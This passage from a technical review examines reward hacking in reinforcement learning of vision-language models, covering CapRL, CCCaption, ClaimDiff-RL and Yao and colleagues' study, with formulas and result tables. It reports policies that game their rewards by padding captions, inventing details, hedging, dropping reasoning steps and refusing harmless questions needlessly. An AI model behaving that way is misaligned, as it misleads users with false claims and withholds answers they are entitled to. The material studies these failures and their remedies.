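The plateau can't show this, because the same model supplied both the training signal and the measurement. Suppose 40 percent of answers contain an error at the start and PERCEVAL catches three-quarters of them, and so flags 30 percent of answers. If the flagged share later settles at 20 percent, the true error rate may have fallen to 27 percent, or it may still be 40 percent, with the policy now making errors that PERCEVAL catches only half the time. A continuing fall would be equally ambiguous, since it could mean that the policy was making fewer errors or that PERCEVAL was missing more of them.

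The benchmark gains are better evidence against serious hacking, because the benchmarks score answers against known solutions that PERCEVAL didn't supply. But they check only the final answer, and a model can get that right while misdescribing something along the way. For a direct test, people or an unrelated model could count the false claims and the total claims in answers from the start and end of training.

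## The same failures under other reinforcement-learning algorithms

Many newer experiments with vision-language models replace PPO with GRPO, which the PERCEVAL runs used, or with the similar RLOO. Their published results include some details that readers have to infer in LLaVA-RLHF's case, such as how answer length changed during training. Depending on the reward, the policies learned to pad captions, write very short ones or refuse needlessly.

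### Comparing answers to the same question

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) and RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) need no value model, because they sample $G$ answers to each question and compute each answer's advantage by comparing the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j, \qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ its standard deviation. If four answers receive 1.6, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, the best one has an advantage of +0.8 under RLOO and +1.6 under GRPO. As in LLaVA-RLHF, an invented sentence shares in the answer's high reward.

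A flaw in the reward exists whichever algorithm optimizes it, but the algorithm affects how quickly the policy exploits the flaw. PPO's value model can inherit the reward model's weaknesses, while GRPO's division by $s$ enlarges small differences in reward. If three answers score 0.80 and a longer one scores 0.82, the longer one gets an advantage of +1.7, slightly more than the best answer in the previous example. Most of the experiments below also get their rewards from fixed rules or from general-purpose models prompted to act as judges, whereas LLaVA-RLHF trained its reward model on human preferences. Because of these differences in algorithm and reward source, the experiments are only indirect evidence about PPO.

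### Captions that grew or shrank with the judge

*CapRL* (Xing, Dong et al., 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B to describe images and compared three rewards, two of which were scores from models that judged the whole caption.

The first judge, UnifiedReward, gave short captions higher scores. Xing and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which included many short captions from text-to-image datasets. In their training curves, average caption length falls steadily until the policy writes nothing but ":description". The version they tested probably predates this collapse, since it still wrote a full paragraph about a chart.

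The second judge was Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself, prompted to rate captions, and it favored long ones. The policy learned to add passages unrelated to the image, including repeated assurances that its caption was high-quality. One sample describes a bar chart showing the percentage of Republicans in each age group who see Donald Trump as fighting for their beliefs. The caption gives 76 and 82 percent for the younger groups and 51 and 68 percent for the older ones, but says the younger groups' figures are lower. The chart shows 92 percent for the group that the caption puts at 51. The caption then discusses generational change and "possible implications".

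The third reward, which Xing and colleagues propose, measures whether a caption is useful for answering questions. It works as follows:

1. A 72-billion-parameter vision-language model writes multiple-choice questions about each image.
2. A smaller one tries to answer them with and without the image. Xing and colleagues keep the questions that it usually gets right with the image and wrong without it.
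3. The policy writes a caption.
4. A text-only language model answers the questions from the caption alone, with the options in random order.
5. The reward is the share of correct answers.

For a caption $c$ and $N$ sampled questions $q_k$ with correct answers $a_k$,

$$R(c)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[M(c,q_k)=a_k\big],$$

where $M$ is the text-only model. The filter in the second step guards against the text shortcuts that Li and colleagues found in preference data. Training on questions that had failed the filter lowered average results by 1.1 points.

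To compare the policies, Xing and colleagues had a text-only model answer questions from eleven benchmarks using only the captions each policy generated. The table includes one benchmark of infographics and one of general images.

| Reward | Average of eleven | InfoVQA (infographics) | SEED (general images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 39.9 | 40.2 | 64.1 |
| UnifiedReward as judge | 38.4 | 33.6 | 61.2 |
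| Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 42.5 | 49.3 | 64.5 |
| Question answering | 48.3 | 64.8 | 70.6 |

Training with the judge that favored long captions still raised the average score by 2.6 points. Some of the extra text must therefore have contained correct information, mostly about charts and infographics, since the score on general images barely changed. Singhal and colleagues found something similar in text-only models, where longer answers were partly padding and partly content.

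The question-answering reward did much better, but the test closely resembles that reward. Both measure how well a small Qwen language model can answer questions from the caption, and neither counts false statements.

### What the questions don't ask about

A caption that contains an invented detail can still receive the full question-answering reward if no question depends on that detail. For example, if the questions about a kitchen photo concern the kettle, the chairs and the stove, adding a cat that isn't there does not lower the reward.

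The reward can even encourage the policy to guess at details that the questions do cover. If the caption omits the detail needed to answer a four-option question, the text-only model has to guess and is right about 25 percent of the time. If the policy instead states a detail with a 40 percent chance of being correct, the expected reward for that question rises from 0.25 to about 0.40, even though the statement is more likely to be false than true.

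Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, found signs of this problem. When they trained with a reward for answering questions and nothing to restrain false claims, correctness dropped markedly late in training while the reward kept rising. They also tested the released CapRL model by splitting its captions into separate claims and having vision-language models check each one. Compared with the model it started from, CapRL answered more questions (51.1 percent against 45.8) but scored slightly lower on correctness (66.9 against 67.8). The drop is small, but it appeared on seven of nine datasets.

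Their remedy, like MOCHa's, pairs two rewards. The completeness reward $R_{\text{comp}}$ is the share of questions that a model can answer from the caption, using questions written by four different models to cover more of the image. The correctness reward $R_{\text{corr}}$ splits the caption into up to five statements and averages a second model's ratings, from 0 to 1, of how well the image supports them. The total is

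$$R=\alpha R_{\text{comp}}+(1-\alpha)R_{\text{corr}},\qquad \alpha=0.05.$$

Tang and colleagues say $\alpha$ is low because hallucinations are rare. With five questions and five statements, one more correct answer adds 0.01 to the reward, while one fully unsupported statement subtracts 0.19.

They trained Qwen3-VL-2B with each reward alone and with both. The table gives results on a chart benchmark and a text-reading benchmark.

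| Reward | ChartQA, completeness | ChartQA, correctness | OCRBench, completeness | OCRBench, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

Rewarding correctness alone caused the clearest loss, lowering completeness on OCRBench by almost ten points. Rewarding completeness alone did less harm than Tang and colleagues' argument would predict, since correctness rose on ChartQA and fell by only 0.4 points on OCRBench. But it also lowered completeness on OCRBench, which it was meant to improve, so these results may depend a good deal on the dataset or on chance. The combined reward improved all four scores, although it raised correctness by an average of only 0.4 points across nine datasets.

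Qwen3-VL-2B rates the statements during training, and the policy starts from the same model. The two probably share many visual errors, as the policy and reward model did in LLaVA-RLHF. The correctness reward is also an average over statements, so a policy could raise it by adding easy true ones. The completeness reward limits this only if the extra statements displace something the questions cover.

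CapRL's developers extended the method to video in *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026). They also added a length term, because a policy might write very long, redundant text to cover more of the possible answers. The term equals 1 up to 2,048 tokens, falls linearly to 0 at 3,072 and stays there. Unlike LLaVA-RLHF's length penalty, which starts with the first token, it doesn't penalize a caption of well over a thousand words. It can prevent extreme padding, but not a few invented sentences in a caption of ordinary length.

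### Fewer false claims and more omissions

Training with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, a much stronger model than the two judges in CapRL, made captions shorter. *ClaimDiff-RL* first fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-32B on long captions and then trained it with GRPO on 10,000 images. In the two baseline runs, Gemini gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10. It received a reference caption in one run and only the image in the other.

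Both policies quickly learned to hallucinate less, but they also left out more facts and wrote much shorter captions, especially without the reference. A likely reason is that a judge detects a false claim more easily than a missing fact. The rank correlation between Gemini's and GPT-5.2's judgments was 0.54 for the number of hallucinations and 0.33 for the number of missing facts. Without the reference, Gemini found 36 percent fewer hallucinations and 45 percent fewer missing facts in the same captions.

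ClaimDiff-RL's own reward makes omissions count. The judge lists the differences between the policy's caption and a reference caption, checks each against the image, and records which caption is wrong and how seriously. The reference can be wrong too. Let $D$ be the number of differences, $E_A$ and $E_B$ the weighted errors of the policy's caption and the reference, and $W$ the weight of the most serious error. When there is at least one difference, the two versions of the reward are

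$$R_{\text{relative}}=\frac12-\frac{E_A-E_B}{2WD},\qquad R_{\text{actor-only}}=1-\frac{E_A}{WD},$$

with the fraction $(E_A-E_B)/(WD)$ kept between −1 and 1. If the captions differ on ten points, and the policy makes three serious errors and the reference five, the relative reward is 0.6 and the actor-only reward 0.7. If there are no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward, so that a caption too vague to disagree with anything doesn't earn the maximum.

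The next table gives results on CAPability, a captioning benchmark whose F1 scores combine correctness and coverage.

| Training | Average F1 | F1 for object counts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 69.5 | 44.1 |
| Single score, with reference | 67.9 | 37.0 |
| Single score, image only | 65.8 | 31.1 |
| Claim differences, relative | 71.5 | 49.8 |
| Claim differences, actor-only | 69.3 | 45.6 |

Both single-score policies became worse at describing images, most clearly at counting objects. The relative reward improved the average by two points.

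Even with separate claims, captions with fewer hallucinations omitted more facts. The researchers varied how heavily the relative reward penalized serious errors and measured the results on 160 images with human-written captions. Captions averaged 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts with equal weights, compared with 1.32 and 0.92 under the heaviest penalty for serious errors. Gemini also counted the errors in this test, so the policy may have learned to avoid the errors that Gemini detects. Three human experts checked about 300 of Gemini's labels and agreed with 87 percent.

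The researchers anticipated that a policy could avoid errors without better visual perception by hedging, as in "possibly a dog" or "a bus or a truck", or by repeating safe details. They instructed the judge to count both as errors, allowing hedges only where the image is unclear. A separate program also searches for hedging phrases and reduces the reward when their number exceeds an allowance that grows with caption length. The researchers warn that policies may still repeat safe details, hedge in wording the program doesn't recognize, or adapt to the judge's preferences.

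### Shorter answers as accuracy rises

Responses can also get shorter when the reward mostly checks whether the final answer is right. In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on about 21,000 questions with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A program could check the answers to about three-quarters of the questions, and a 7B reward model scored the responses to the rest.

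Gulhane and Indurthi report that the accuracy reward rose during training while responses became steadily shorter. The trained model wrote less than the SFT model, often at the expense of correctness, and they call this reward hacking through brevity. A checker that scores only the final answer doesn't reward the explanation before it, so the policy can drop unnecessary steps without lowering its reward. It may then drop steps it needs on harder questions.

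Their penalty applies only to incorrect responses that are shorter than the shortest correct one in the same group:

$$R^{\lambda}_i=-\min\big(\max(\lambda_{\min}-\lambda_i,\,0),\;P_{\max}\big),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the length of the incorrect response, $\lambda_{\min}$ the length of the shortest correct one and $P_{\max}$ the largest allowed penalty. Suppose a group contains correct responses of 120 and 200 tokens and incorrect ones of 80 and 150. The 80-token response falls 40 tokens short and loses 40 points or $P_{\max}$, whichever is smaller. The other three lose nothing.

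The design does not reward length in general. It does not penalize short correct responses, and an incorrect response gains nothing from padding beyond the length of the shortest correct one. Padding up to that length does help, even if the added text contains no reasoning. The threshold also falls if correct responses become shorter, so incorrect ones can shorten too and still avoid the penalty.

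The penalty kept response length stable during training but did not improve average accuracy, which stayed at 43.1 across five reasoning benchmarks. Each benchmark score was averaged over three training runs. Adding the penalty raised the MathVerse score from 41.9 to 44.5 and lowered the MATH-Vision score from 25.9 to 24.1. None of the five benchmarks measures hallucination in the explanations.

Gulhane and Indurthi found that the learned reward model tended to favor wordy explanations over correct ones when they used it for all questions. In the same project, a rule-based reward was followed by shorter answers.

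### A controlled test from 2B to 32B

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* varies the reward and the size of the model while keeping most other settings fixed. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward, which they call outcome-only, depends on whether the model refused and on the question's label, which the model doesn't see.

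| Question | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous (only in some runs) | +2 | +0.5 |

Yao and colleagues made this reward lopsided on purpose. In the runs without ambiguous questions, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the chance that a question is risky is above one in three. In the training data for those runs, 36 percent of the questions are risky, so a policy that refused everything without looking at the images would get an average reward of +0.12, and one that answered everything would get −0.12.

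A length penalty of 0.01 points per word, meant to discourage padding, further strengthens the incentive to refuse. If a full answer takes 100 words and a refusal takes eight, the threshold falls from 33 to 23 percent.

To measure hacking, Yao and colleagues showed each answer to Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model from the same family, together with the image, the question's label and a reference answer. The hacking rate is the share of the policy's answers that this judge labels as hacking:

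$$\text{RHR}=\Pr\big[\text{judge}(y_{\text{policy}})=\text{hacking}\big].$$

They also computed the rate among only those samples where the training reward $r$ was higher for the policy's answer than for the SFT model's:

$$\text{NRFR}=\Pr\big[\text{judge}(y_{\text{policy}})=\text{hacking}\;\big|\;r(y_{\text{policy}})>r(y_{\text{SFT}})\big].$$

For example, suppose 40 of 100 answers involve hacking, and the reward rose on 60 answers, 30 of which involve hacking. The hacking rate is then 40 percent overall but 50 percent among answers whose reward rose, so the reward gains fall disproportionately on bad answers. Yao and colleagues found this pattern in several settings, including the 2B and 32B models under two different rewards, and concluded that reinforcement learning actively creates new failures.

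The second rate doesn't quite show that, because it compares rewards, not failures. If the SFT model needlessly refuses in 20 words and the trained policy does so in eight, the length penalty gives the policy's refusal a higher score, so it counts toward the rate even though the SFT model failed in the same way. The SFT model's own hacking rate would show how many failures were new.

Two further rewards use additional information. The answer-aware reward gives the model credit for using words from a reference answer, and the evidence-aware reward also checks the words in the model's answer against a list of things visible in the image. The table gives the hacking rates on 320 test questions without ambiguous cases.

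| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware (keywords) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Under the outcome-only reward, hacking fell by more than half from the smallest model to the largest. Larger models may be better at telling risky questions from harmless ones, which would leave them with fewer uncertain cases in which refusing raises the reward. Yet the judge scored 54.9 percent of the 32B model's answers lower than the SFT model's answers to the same questions. Most of these can't have been hacking by the judge's definition, and even a slight drop counted as worse. The average decline was 0.64 points on a ten-point scale.

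The answer-aware reward improved the average score at every size, though 26.4 percent of the 32B model's answers were still worse. Part of this improvement may come from how Yao and colleagues measured it, because the reward favors words from a reference answer and the judge also scores against one.

The judge's instructions define "hacking" in these figures as needless refusals, stock phrases, irrelevant or generic replies, and answers written to look safe. An answer that mentions a nonexistent fork doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, so the rates mainly measure excessive caution. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's biases may affect the rates, and they report no human check of its labels.

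A smaller experiment with questions about charts comes closer to the pattern in LLaVA-RLHF. The reward depended only on the answer's format. As the 2B model trained, the reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. The ratios aren't directly comparable, because the first depends partly on how low the reward started. Accuracy gained per point of reward is a better measure. It was 0.17 for the format reward and 0.72 to 0.77 for rewards that depended on the answer's content.

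### Checking evidence with keywords or with a model

Adding the keyword check to the answer-aware reward raised the hacking rate at all four sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. Each difference is only about seven to eleven of the 320 answers, so the consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single difference.

The formulas suggest why the check could do harm. If $C$ is the set of content words in the answer, $C_{\text{ref}}$ the set in the reference answer and $E$ the list of things in the image, the check adds

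$$0.75\sqrt{\frac{|C\cap E|}{|E|}}\;-\;1.6\,\frac{|\{t\in C: t\notin C_{\text{ref}}\cup E\}|}{|C|}.$$

The first part rewards an answer for mentioning listed items, even if it says nothing correct about them. Because of the square root, the first few mentions add the most. For a list of 19 items, the average length, naming one adds 0.17 points and naming five adds 0.38. The second part penalizes every content word found in neither source, even if it is true. An answer with "sofa" loses reward if the list has only "couch". The safest approach is therefore to reuse listed words and leave out accurate details that aren't on the list.

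For charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a model that checks whether the image supports the answer's main claims. Hacking fell from 10.0 percent with the answer-aware reward to 8.5 percent with the added check. They conclude that visual evidence helps only when the verifier is reliable.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison changes the task along with the verifier. Qwen3-VL-235B also both checks the charts during training and judges the results, so the policy may have learned what this model accepts as well as how to read charts. Using both verifiers on the same task, with people or an unrelated model as the final judge, would separate these explanations.

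### How much the algorithm matters

In a separate stress test, Yao and colleagues gave +5 points for one exact refusal sentence and at most +1 for anything else, whatever the image showed. GRPO policies had hacking rates of 48 to 53 percent across the 2B, 4B and 8B models, while RLOO policies reached 67 to 68 percent. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO that limits updates differently, the rate fell from 67.2 percent at 2B to 45.5 percent at 8B.

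Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO dilutes extreme rewards by normalizing them within each group of answers. If one of eight answers earns +5 and the others −1, the +5 answer has an advantage of +6 under RLOO but only +2.6 under GRPO. However, GRPO was the slowest of the three to raise the reward, so a longer GRPO run might have produced as much hacking as RLOO did.

The comparison did not include PPO. PPO's advantage estimates would depend on how well the value model predicted the five-point refusal, so with the same reward its rate could have been close to GRPO's, close to RLOO's, or different from both.
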